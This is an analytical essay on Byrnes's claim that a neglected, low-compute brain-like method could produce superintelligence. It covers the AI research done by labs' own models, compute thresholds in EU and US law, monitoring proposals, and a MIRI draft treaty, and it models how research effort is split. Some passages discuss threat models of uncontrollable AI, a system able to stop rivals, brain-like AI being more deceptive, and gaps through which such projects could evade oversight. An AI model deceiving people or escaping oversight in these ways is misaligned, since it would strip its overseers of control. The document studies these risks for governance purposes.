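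The large laboratories' own models do a growing share of their research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had what it calls an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had still needed to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

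Small groups can rent many of the same models, so they get some of this help too. The large laboratories get it earlier and in larger amounts. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a model nobody outside the company could use, and a company that owns its data centres can run thousands of research agents at cost. Most of those agents are presumably improving LLMs. If a laboratory assigned even a few per cent of them to unfashionable methods, it could search more of the field than all the neolabs together.

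LLM agents might find the next method themselves, which would make the discovery one more step in a steady process of AIs improving AI. Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs will remain research tools, in the same category as Google's search engine and PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks. He adds that he isn't sure he would care if LLMs did find the method.

The first answer has held up only in part since 2025. A tool that leads a quarter of a company's research is no longer much like a search engine. But independent evidence partly supports him on the kind of research that matters here. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases is a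 small sample, and the models have improved since.

In Byrnes's own theory the right method is a simple algorithm, which should be easier for a blind search to find, and agents can try far more short programs than people can. But he also expects the method to do worse than LLMs on everything until late in its development, so agents that ranked candidates by present performance would reject it, much as reviewers rejected neural networks. The agents would need some other sign of promise, and it is not obvious what that would be.

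The second answer is reasonable for someone studying how to make the resulting AI safe. But if an incumbent's agents discover the method, it comes from inside a large company, not from an unknown team in a basement, and the company's own staff may not immediately understand what their agents have found. The incumbent's lead might still be short. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could build such a system once the method was known, so the incumbent would stay ahead only while it kept the method secret, unless its system became strong enough to stop the others.

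## What the argument implies for monitoring AI research

If an overlooked method can produce powerful AI, somebody outside the project needs to notice it in time. Governments now watch mainly for large training runs and the rich companies that pay for them. This works for the current approach, but whether it would work for a different one depends on how much compute the new method needs, which Byrnes and his critics dispute.

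### What regulators look for now

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the models' dangers and report serious incidents. Under the current text of *Article 51*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, regulators presume that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can also place a model in the class itself, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the article has applied since 2 August 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed other parts of it, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

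The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or started training a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same compute and revenue tests.

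| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Separate EU rules | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Status | Applies since August 2025 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 |

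The signing and starting dates for Illinois come from a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. The main difference between the state laws is that Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as the first among the states. California had planned audits too, but the bill's backers dropped them and raised the revenue threshold to answer opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

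American legislators disagree about much of AI regulation, but they hardly disagree about which developers to watch. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law on 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the dispute over whether it should override the states. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers who train models above 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A Utah bill that died in the state senate this year had the same compute threshold and almost the same revenue test (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

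SSI, Sutskever's laboratory, is a good test case for these rules. It has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, so it is probably not a large frontier developer under either state law, however much compute it uses. If it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, California would still require it to report critical safety incidents and to publish a short report when it released the model. But only large frontier developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. SSI says it will release nothing until it has a safe superintelligence, so the release report might come too late to be useful.

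The state laws also apply only to foundation models, which they define as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks. A program that learns from its own experience, as AlphaZero did, has no broad data set in the ordinary sense. A court might stretch "broad data set" to cover such a program, but the phrase describes an LLM's training much better.

The EU's AI Act has a different gap. Article 2 (reproduced in AGORA) exempts AI that is built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. The purpose, according to a recital (on artificialintelligenceact.eu), is to respect the freedom of science. A company that uses an unreleased model in its own business may still fall under the Act. A small group that is only experimenting probably does not, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive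 while its developers are still experimenting.

California's legislators deliberately left small developers out of SB 53. They wrote in the law that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and need another law. The harder part is recognizing when the models have begun to pose that risk.

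### Five hundred times below the threshold

*Foom & Doom 1* allows a direct comparison. The brain-like system that Byrnes expects would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. The EU's threshold is 500 times as high:

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10²²) = 500

The American thresholds are 5,000 times as high. His critics' estimates give very different results.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10²⁵ | Against 10²⁶ |
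|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain-like system | 2 × 10²² | 500 times below | 5,000 times below |
| One human lifetime, as a commenter estimates it | 3 × 10²³ | 33 times below | 330 times below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times above | 5 times below |
| Greenblatt's first brain-like systems | 3 × 10²⁶ | 30 times above | 3 times above |

Regulators could lower the thresholds. The EU's article requires the Commission to amend its figure when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). However, the department must keep the definitions aimed at models "at the frontier" and at well-resourced developers, so the review seems unlikely to extend them to a low-compute method from a small group.

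A compute threshold low enough to catch Byrnes's system would also catch far too many other training runs. Ten H100 chips reach 10²² FLOP in under twelve days. At the 2025 price of about $200,000 for one human lifetime of compute, that run would cost less than $7,000. Many university groups would cross the threshold several times a year. Even with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, analysts expect the number of models above it to grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

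Monitoring could also be too slow. Byrnes doesn't rule out one training run taking the method from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence within a week. In that case, California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would be too long, and an annual review could miss the change entirely. Illinois's 72-hour deadline would be short enough, but neither state's reporting duty applies to a developer whose model stays under the compute threshold.

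### Byrnes on regulation and campaigns

Byrnes wants AGI to come later rather than sooner, but he doubts that existing efforts to slow or regulate it will do much. He thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where every giant data centre was and what code it ran, because tens of thousands of actors could train such a system once the method is known. He calls a set of ten H100s "all-but-impossible to track or govern". The policies he views more favourably do not depend on compute. He would like governments to announce that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. He also thinks that changes to liability might help, though he has no strong opinion, and a liability rule would apply to developers of any size.

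He also worries about campaigns to pause AI, because they focus on LLMs. He thinks progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online. These researchers also dislike LLMs, so they can present their work as the answer to the campaigners' complaints. He says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to build something more powerful than LLMs already describes the work in safety-sounding terms such as controllability, robustness, adaptability or interpretability. He believes most of them are sincere, and expects them to persuade colleagues and regulators too.

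LeCun's warning about agents that can't predict the effects of their actions is a reason to worry about LLMs and also a reason to fund his company, which is developing world models. He may be right that a system that plans with a world model is easier to control. But someone who joined a campaign out of fear of superintelligence would be making a mistake by their own standards if they then supported a more capable design because it isn't an LLM.

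Byrnes himself gives a reasonable defense of campaigners who focus on LLMs. People gave general warnings about future machines for 75 years, starting with Alan Turing, and hardly anyone listened. The public began to care when the warnings were about chatbots it could see. Byrnes regrets this but doesn't dispute it. He still thinks education about the risk that doesn't focus on LLMs is worthwhile, partly because it helps safety research.

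### If powerful AI needs vast compute

If Greenblatt is correct, the thresholds cover the right training runs. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. That first run would exceed the EU's threshold, and probably California's.

He has some historical support. The strongest neural networks since 2012 have needed more and more compute, and small models that did well on a narrow test, such as the Tiny Recursive Model, did not overtake large ones. The thresholds are also practical. A developer can estimate its compute before training, an inspector can check it against chips and electricity bills, and most of the field is exempt. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, pointed out that the companies above the 10²⁶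 threshold are spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their models.

Thresholds work worst for systems between these two estimates. Suppose the first powerful version of a new method takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times a human lifetime. It would fall below every threshold in the first table but cost about $2 million, more than most university groups spend on a run. Regulators could find projects of that size if they knew what to look for. In the EU, the Commission could even classify such a model as a systemic risk under current law, provided it knew the model existed. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* sets out the criteria. The first three are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, and the compute, and a brain-like system might score low on all of them. It should score high on later criteria, which include performance in tests and the ability to learn new tasks.

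### Watching more of the field

On Byrnes's account, if researchers working on toy models publish what they do, most of the work leading to the new method will be public, at least until someone decides to stop publishing. Monitors could follow that work by scanning papers and code.

In the early 2010s IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). It paid several teams to write software that would read scientific papers and patents and identify emerging technical fields. Dewey Murdick, who managed FUSE, later tested a related method with Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (2020). They grouped papers into narrow research communities and forecast which would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. Across hundreds of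 thousands of forecasts, they beat FUSE's benchmarks in six of nine major fields of science and met them in 10 of 11 computing disciplines.

The method has a real record of prediction, but it predicts how many papers a research community will produce, and growth in papers is not growth in what machines can do. Neural networks had plenty of papers after the mid-1990s, when they were poorly regarded at the leading conferences. The method also needs a community that already exists. A scan of this kind should have picked up deep learning soon after 2012, but by then three researchers had already won ImageNet with it. It is much less clear that the scan would have picked it up in 2007.

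People and money are easier to follow than ideas. The bidders for Hinton's company saw its value before it had a product, and journalists now follow Silver and LeCun closely. This tracking works well for famous researchers who need a billion dollars, but poorly for an unknown group with ten chips. Companies that rent out chips know more than the press, and governments could ask them to report unusual customers. However, a run as small as Byrnes expects would not look unusual.

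Two reports from 2025 took the tracking further. In January, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. From public statements by leading Chinese scientists, their research and government announcements, William Hannas and his colleagues found that China invests in LLMs but also supports other routes to general AI, including brain-inspired ones. American and European companies have concentrated on LLMs and might have little to fall back on. The report recommended that the US government support alternative approaches and look more closely at Chinese research. A few months later, the think tank RAND published *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*. William Marcellino and his colleagues doubted that ever larger LLMs would be enough for AGI, described several alternatives, and advised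 policymakers not to rely only on scaling.

Both are useful inventories, but neither is a forecast that anyone can score. In the same month that CSET published its report, DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese LLM, frightened investors. An analyst who had read the report and turned away from LLMs would have been watching the wrong research. The report may still be right about the longer term, since the alternatives it lists may take many years and LLMs have not yet stalled.

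Testing systems gives better evidence than counting papers. The ARC Prize Foundation's part-by-part examination of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a good example. A public body could do the same for any small system whose results seem out of proportion to its compute.

A monitor who tested only the small neural networks of the 1980s would have agreed with the sceptics. Training a system with one, ten and a hundred times as much compute, and measuring how fast it improves, would reveal more. Byrnes points out that a brain-like AI would keep learning after its developers finished training it, so it might fail a test and later work out the answer by itself. A monitor would therefore need to measure how quickly it learns, which takes longer than asking it questions.

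Rechecking old methods is the cheapest proposal on the list and the one best supported by the history of neural networks. Researchers could keep a register of methods abandoned for lack of compute or data, estimate how much each would need, and rerun the key experiment whenever compute becomes ten times cheaper. If the price halves every two years, researchers would rerun each experiment about every seven years, so a register of thirty methods would require four or five experiments a year. Norvig's network from the early 1980s would have come up for review around 1988, 1995 and 2001.

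### What wider monitoring would cost

Because so few neglected papers later succeed, even a good scanner for them would raise mostly false alarms. Van Raan counted 1.16 million ignored engineering and computer science papers, of which 367 later took off. A scanner that flagged 80% of the future successes and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would be remarkably good. Yet it would flag about 294 papers that later succeed and about 11,600 that do not, so only one flag in forty would be right. One person could read all the flagged papers in about seven years, at an hour each, but would have to recognize within that hour any promise that the field had missed for ten years.

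False alarms do more harm once officials act on them. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with its millions of views and striking score, would surely have set off any alarm in the summer of 2025. A few weeks of testing in response would do little harm, but if officials responded with a licence requirement or a visit from the authorities, researchers with odd ideas would learn to keep quiet about them, and the monitors would lose their best source of information.

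Reporting requirements would burden academic groups most, since a professor with three students can't pay lawyers to write a safety framework as OpenAI can. This is one reason for monitors to read what is already public rather than ask every laboratory for reports. Extending whistleblower protection to small developers would also place little burden on them. SB 53 protects only employees of frontier developers, so it doesn't cover someone who gets an alarming result on a fifteen-person team with little compute.

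Publicity may be the most serious drawback of monitoring. A government list of neglected methods that might lead to superintelligence would be an officially endorsed guide for anyone who wanted to build one. Byrnes expects the final stage to go even faster if word gets out about how brain-like AI works. Yet if the discoverers keep quiet, outsiders can't publicly assess the risk, and few safety researchers will be able to work on it. The only solution he offers is to do the safety work now, while the method is still obscure. Monitors could publish their methods and keep their findings confidential, as intelligence agencies do. But outsiders would then have to trust them without seeing the evidence or being able to check their record.

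A monitoring body that tests an obscure system seriously, by training it with a hundred times more compute than its inventors had, is doing the research it was set up to watch. If the system turns out to be powerful, the monitoring body will have been the first to build a powerful version of it.

### Restricting the research itself

Some people conclude that governments should stop the research rather than only monitor it. The fullest proposal comes from MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and tracks AI chips to verify the limits. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require supervision of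 those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10²² falls just inside the supervised range, so a version of the method twice as efficient would escape. Sixteen H100s, which a group could keep without supervision, would finish the run in

2 × 10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 million seconds

or just over two weeks. Even these very strict limits on hardware would therefore barely touch his scenario. MIRI's team saw that better methods could undermine a limit on compute, which is why the draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or that makes the treaty harder to verify. They admit that new development methods could still weaken the agreement, and that the political will for it does not exist.

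The case for limiting research is that a limit on compute alone would push talent in the worst direction, toward methods that need fewer chips. If large training runs were illegal, the researchers who now make LLMs bigger would have a strong reason to look for such methods. DeepSeek's engineers made unusually good use of their hardware when export controls restricted what they could buy. So anyone who wants a strict cap on compute and thinks Byrnes might be right also has to consider limits on research.

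Byrnes does not support such limits, mainly because he thinks they can't work. He calls regulating people who play with toy models and post the results online "a hell of an ask", and thinks it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, even if it were a good idea. Governments can keep nuclear secrets out of public archives, but he finds it hard to imagine them treating small AI experiments the same way. He cites an American attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm, which failed to stop it spreading and which, he says, the courts struck down as unconstitutional. If he means the encryption software of the 1990s, that ruling did not stand. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls violated freedom of speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the controls before it could decide. The software had spread around the world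 despite the controls.

The treaty would also have to define what it bans. Nobody knows which idea leads to superintelligence, so officials would have to judge unpublished ideas by their promise, which experts did badly with neural networks. A narrow ban would probably miss the dangerous method, while a broad one would cover much of machine learning. A broad ban would also cover some of neuroscience, including work on Alzheimer's disease or on how children learn to speak, because Byrnes expects the algorithm to come from understanding the cortex. It would even cover some of the safety research he thinks people should be doing now, since he studies the brain to find out how a brain-like AI might go wrong.

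## What the argument implies for research portfolios

Funders who accept that some neglected method may later produce powerful AI still have to decide how much to spend on such methods. Philosophers and economists have studied this problem in general terms, and their results favour some hedging, even on methods that look poor. But those results assume that success is good, and in AI the neglected method might be the dangerous one.

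### Dividing a hundred researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or build toy models and guess. They agree that X-rays offer each chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they have not yet found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better with a few people building models.

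In Kitcher's simplest version, a method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few researchers and then levels off:

chance of success with *n* researchers = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly the chance of success rises as more people work on it. He assumes that at most one of two rival methods can work, so the chance that one of them works is the sum of their separate chances.

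Suppose that approach A, the main line, succeeds with chance 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20)), and that approach B, the neglected one, succeeds with chance 0.1(1 − e^(−*n*/5)). B looks six times less promising. If all 100 available researchers work on A, the chance of success is 59.6%. The hundredth of them adds only about 0.02 percentage points, while the first person to work on B would add 1.8, nearly ninety times as much. The best split is the one at which an extra researcher would add the same to either approach. If *m* people work on B, that means

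0.03 × e^(−(100 − *m*)/20) = 0.02 × e^(−*m*/5)

which gives *m* ≈ 18.4. With 18 people on B, the total chance of success rises to 68.7%.

The estimate for B could easily be wrong, but the best split changes surprisingly little.

| B's ceiling | Best number on B | Gain over putting everyone on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | None |
| 1% | 9 | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 16 | 4.3 points |
| 10% | 18 | 9.1 points |
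| 20% | 21 | 18.9 points |

Halving B's ceiling removes fewer than three people from B. Ignoring B is also the worse error, since it loses 9.1 points if the 10% was justified, whereas putting 18 people on B loses 0.6 points if B is hopeless.

Much of this apparently strong support for spreading effort comes from favourable assumptions. If A and B can both work, and their successes are independent, some of B's successes are redundant because A succeeds too. The best number to assign to B then falls only to 15, but the gain from spreading effort shrinks to 3.4 points.

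The example also assumes that the funder knows which neglected method is B. Suppose instead that there are ten neglected methods and nobody can tell which of them deserves the 10% ceiling, so each gets a ceiling of 1%. The best plan keeps 67 people on A and spreads the other third of the researchers across the ten methods, about three on each, and the gain is only about 3 points. This is closer to the real position of someone who accepts the weak claim but has no particular method in mind.

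Small teams may also achieve almost nothing. In Kitcher's other version, progress follows an S-shaped curve and is slow until a method has enough people. If B needed 40 people to reach its 10% ceiling, ten people would get it less than a sixth of the way there. The best number to put on B would be 36, and a token team of five would add 0.3 points. With ten such methods at 1% each, the best plan assigns nobody to any of them.

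The Toronto team of 2012 shows that a small group is sometimes enough to make a neglected approach succeed, though it relied on cheap chips and labelled photographs that other people had paid for.

### Why researchers crowd together

Kitcher thought ambition might divide researchers well between methods without a planner. If everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of a prize, each researcher will prefer a method that is likely to work and has few people on it. In the example above, the split settles with 13 people on B, and the chance of success is 68.5%, almost as high as the best possible.

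Ambition works less well when a method needs a critical mass. If B needed ten people to reach its ceiling, someone who left A alone would cut their chance of the prize from about 0.6% to 0.28%. Three people who left together would each have a 0.72% chance. Kitcher therefore saw some use in powerful laboratory heads, who can take their whole group with them. Several of Silver's former colleagues have made a similar move by joining his new company. But if B needed 40 people, no group of any size would gain by leaving A, even though the community would do best with 36 people on B.

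Commercial incentives create another problem. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2012) considers a scientist who divides his time between a technology that sells now and an alternative that may replace it later. By the time the alternative sells, somebody else may have improved on his version and taken the profit, leaving him little for early work that the later inventors needed. Kortum, in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, makes the point by asking why there were no better electric cars yet.

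The effect can be large. Suppose that the alternative has an even chance of taking over, that each improvement raises quality by 20%, and that the chance of making one grows with the square root of the time spent on it. If rivals have a 50% chance of improving on the scientist's work first, then by Acemoglu's equations he spends about 4% of his time on the alternative, while 11% would be best for society. If the rivals' chance is 90%, he spends 0.2%, while 12% would be best. So scientists gain less by preparing for the next method when their field moves faster.

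AI doesn't fit this model perfectly. The Toronto group sold a company that had no product, and investors have given LeCun's AMI Labs a billion dollars with no sales expected soon. People who can sell a company, or raise money on their reputation, collect some of the reward early. The model applies better to an obscure researcher with an odd idea, such as Werbos in the 1970s.

Acemoglu suggests that researchers with unusual tastes or beliefs partly make up for the shortage, because they work on alternatives without much hope of profit. One such researcher, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, told an interviewer in 2017 that backpropagation had been "cool math" for decades before it accomplished anything. He hoped his own work might follow the same course, perhaps after another couple of decades.

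However, Acemoglu also warns that even several episodes in which more variety would have helped do not prove that it was the better choice beforehand, because that depends on what it would have cost to back all the other methods too. This warning applies to Tenenbaum's reasoning and to the whole argument from neural networks.

Philosophers of science have since studied how long a community should stay divided. In one set of simulations, scientists choose repeatedly between two methods whose true success rates differ very slightly. Each uses the method they think is better, and revises that opinion based on their own results and those of some colleagues. Communities in which everyone saw all the results settled on the worse method more often than communities with few contacts. A run of bad luck made everyone drop the better method at once, and then nobody was producing evidence that could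 restore confidence in it. Stubborn scientists prevented this, but those with few contacts still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

Stomach ulcers are a favourite example of how sharing results can do harm. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the human stomach, and most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for establishing the link. Other scholars doubt that this one study had so much influence. The finding that sharing results can do harm also depends on the settings of the simulations, so it is a poor reason for a field to publish less. The benefit of temporary variety depends less on those settings.

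Funders have difficulty telling whether a method's lack of success is temporary. Someone who backed Cyc for the sake of variety would have needed a rule for when to stop during its 40 years, and the same rule might have ended support for neural networks in 2000. A cheaper option is to stop funding a method but keep its code, data and a few of its experts, so that researchers can try it again when conditions change.

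### How concentrated AI research is

Whether the field needs more variety depends partly on how much it already has. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) used software to sort by topic the AI papers among 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020. On measures of how evenly papers were spread over topics, variety rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from 2017. Research involving companies was narrower than the rest on every measure.

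Among 188 organisations that published a lot on AI, those with the narrowest research for their size included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, though these estimates are rough. A government that moved research money from companies to the most famous universities might therefore get less variety than it hoped for.

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. Inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and then rose, which they think may be due to deep learning. Klinger and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI preprints became more varied from 2012 to 2017. The sources may explain the difference, since almost all the AI preprints date from after 2012, while Zhou and colleagues also cover decades of journals. Both studies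 suggest that the field had narrowed, or at least stopped broadening, by about 2020. The biggest topic in the early 1990s was the multi-layer perceptron, so neural networks have led the field's output in two separate periods.

More recent studies count LLM papers directly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers with "language model" among their keywords at five leading AI conferences. They found fewer than 340 a year up to 2022, 944 in 2023, and 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of that year's 19,800 papers. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) gives a similar share, around 20%, for machine-learning conferences in 2024.

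Papers without that keyword rose from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,000 in 2025 by Khanbayov and Kurban's count, so these figures do not show other topics dying out. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 2020 to 2025, lists some older subjects, including machine translation and networks for graph-shaped data, as flat or declining, and describes a shift towards safety, agents and systems that combine text with images. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that computer science is coalescing around deep learning and generative AI, while the variety of topics in physics and mathematics has barely changed.

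Research on different topics can depend on the same method, though. Image and text researchers now often use the same transformer networks, so a conference with hundreds of topics could still offer little protection if transformers reached a limit. Paper counts are also a better measure of how many people work on an approach than of how much money it gets. About four fifths of the field's papers are on something other than LLMs, far more than the 18 in 100 in the worked example, but these alternatives get very little of the spending on computers. Which measure matters depends on what a new method needs. If Byrnes is right, a few people are enough, but Sutskever says his research now needs a large computer.

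A funder might also want to know which alternatives are about to grow. Khanbayov and Kurban devised an early signal from publication patterns up to 2021 and tested whether it predicted which topics would surge between 2023 and 2025. It flagged 63% of the topics that surged, and 27% of the topics it flagged surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics. For 2026 to 2028 it flags five topics. Four, such as agents and models that reason at length, mostly extend LLMs, and the fifth is world models. Like other forecasts based on counting papers, the signal would miss a method that few people publish on.

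### When success is the danger

In the worked example, moving 18 people to B raises the chance of success by about 9 percentage points. If success means powerful AI that its developers cannot control, the move raises the risk of that outcome by the same amount.

If B's success is worth half as much as A's, perhaps because B would arrive with less warning, the effect is the same as halving B's ceiling, and 16 people should still work on it. The best number of people to assign to B reaches zero only when its success is worth about a hundredth of A's. But if B's success would do harm, nobody should work on it, however likely it is to succeed. The decision therefore depends less on how promising B is than on whether its success would be good.

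The case for funding alternatives to LLMs differs between funders. A laboratory that might lose its business if LLMs stalled has good reason to fund them. So does a government that fears falling behind, which is why the CSET and RAND reports of 2025 advised American policymakers to look beyond LLMs. Funding alternatives as a hedge makes much less sense for a foundation whose purpose is to reduce the risk from AI, because a stall in LLMs would give it more time to prepare.

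Byrnes takes the second view. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the most dangerous work on AI capabilities is research that aims to replace LLMs with something more powerful. He writes that he "desperately" hopes the people trying to discover how the cortex learns keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for making the resulting AI safe.

One reply is that others will pay for the research anyway, which is fair when the method already has rich backers. A $10 million grant to AMI Labs would add about 1% to the money it has raised. The same grant to five people with no other funding could pay for most of their work for the next few years. A grant therefore has more effect on neglected research, and for the same reason is more likely to speed up the development of a dangerous method.

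Another reply is that some alternatives might be safer than LLMs. Klinger and colleagues want more variety partly because deep learning is brittle and hard to inspect, and Marcus and LeCun both claim that their methods would be more reliable. A funder could back an alternative on these grounds, but it should ask whether the method would still be safer if it became very powerful. A small program's reasoning may be easy to follow at first but hard to follow once the program has learned a million times as much.

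### Preparing for AI that nobody has built

Safety research can hedge without the same drawback, provided that it doesn't reveal how to build the system. Byrnes mainly studies how the brain produces drives such as curiosity and compassion, and leaves aside how the cortex learns. If he succeeds, developers of a brain-like AI might be able to give it good motives. His work would probably still help someone who wanted to build one sooner, but less than a theory of the cortex would.

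He guesses that more than 95% of people in the field expect superintelligence to come from LLMs. He says that many of them agree, when asked, that AI methods could change greatly before then, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't. If he is right, the field's research portfolio is more concentrated on LLMs than its members' stated beliefs justify.

He argues for starting now because he expects brain-like AI to develop too quickly for people to begin once the method looks important. He also expects it to be much harder to align than LLMs and much more inclined to deceive. He doesn't think early brain-like systems could help, because by the time they were good enough to do useful safety research, inventing a superintelligence would need only a little more trial and error, while the safety research would still need difficult new ideas. People can prepare before the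 method exists because they can already study brains.

The main argument against Byrnes is that nobody can test a safety technique on a system that does not exist. Researchers who work on LLMs can find out within a week that an idea fails, while those who work on a hypothetical design may spend years on a problem that the real system doesn't have. Hundreds of millions of people already use LLMs, so a mistake about them does harm now, and if Byrnes is wrong, LLMs will be the systems that matter most.

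A calculation like Kitcher's clarifies what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers, powerful AI has a 90% chance of coming from LLMs and a 10% chance of coming from a brain-like method, and *n* researchers working on either kind have a 1 − e^(−*n*/300) chance of making it safe in time. The best plan puts about 170 people, or 17%, on the brain-like method. If the brain-like method's chance is 5%, the best share is about 6%, and if it is 20%, the best share is about 29%. If Byrnes's guess about the field is close, the share of researchers now working on brain-like methods is lower than most of these figures.

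If people working on a system they can't see get less than about a third as much done as people who study LLMs, the best number of researchers to put on the brain-like method is zero, even with a 10% chance that it comes first. So someone can agree with Byrnes about the odds and still put everyone on LLMs. For the two sides, settling how much early work achieves is at least as important as settling which method will win.

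Early work on the general properties of a method may hold up better than work on particular designs, and the history of neural networks gives a little evidence for this. Someone who tried to design safeguards for ChatGPT in 2005 would have wasted most of the effort, because the transformer did not exist and nobody knew that predicting text would produce such capable systems. But anyone could already see that neural networks were opaque, and Yudkowsky was warning about it. Research on how to look inside a trained network could have started on the small networks of the day, and it would have been useful whichever design came later.

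The case for early work also depends on how much warning people expect, and it is strongest for the small minority of the field who expect little. If Christiano is right that a new method will attract attention while it is still worse than the old one, safety researchers can move to it when it appears, with the help of LLMs, and will then have something to test.

AE Studio, a software consultancy in Los Angeles, has run a programme of "neglected approaches" to alignment since 2023. The company argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible ways to align AI, so it is worth trying many unpopular ones, even though it expects most to fail. One of its projects trains a model to represent itself and other people in similar ways, in the hope that it will deceive them less. In the company's tests on language models, this training reduced deceptive answers.

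Funding everything on AE Studio's list would be a hedge against the failure of the usual safety techniques, but most of that work would not help if brain-like AI replaced LLMs, as in Byrnes's scenario. A perfect plan for brain-like AI would likewise do little for the safety of the next LLM.

Figures for how safety money divides between kinds of AI are hard to find. Byrnes's 95% is a guess about people's beliefs, not a measure of spending. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research, in 21 areas. Nearly all the areas concerned present-day models, although one was for new long-shot ideas for aligning superintelligence. This focus is consistent with Byrnes's impression, but it was one round of grants from one funder, and laboratories pay for much of the research on their own models.

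Some work could serve both purposes. Byrnes wants researchers to develop ways of testing a new system in isolation before anyone needs them, and a team could build much of this using LLMs. A brain-like system would keep learning, so the team would have to repeat the tests regularly.
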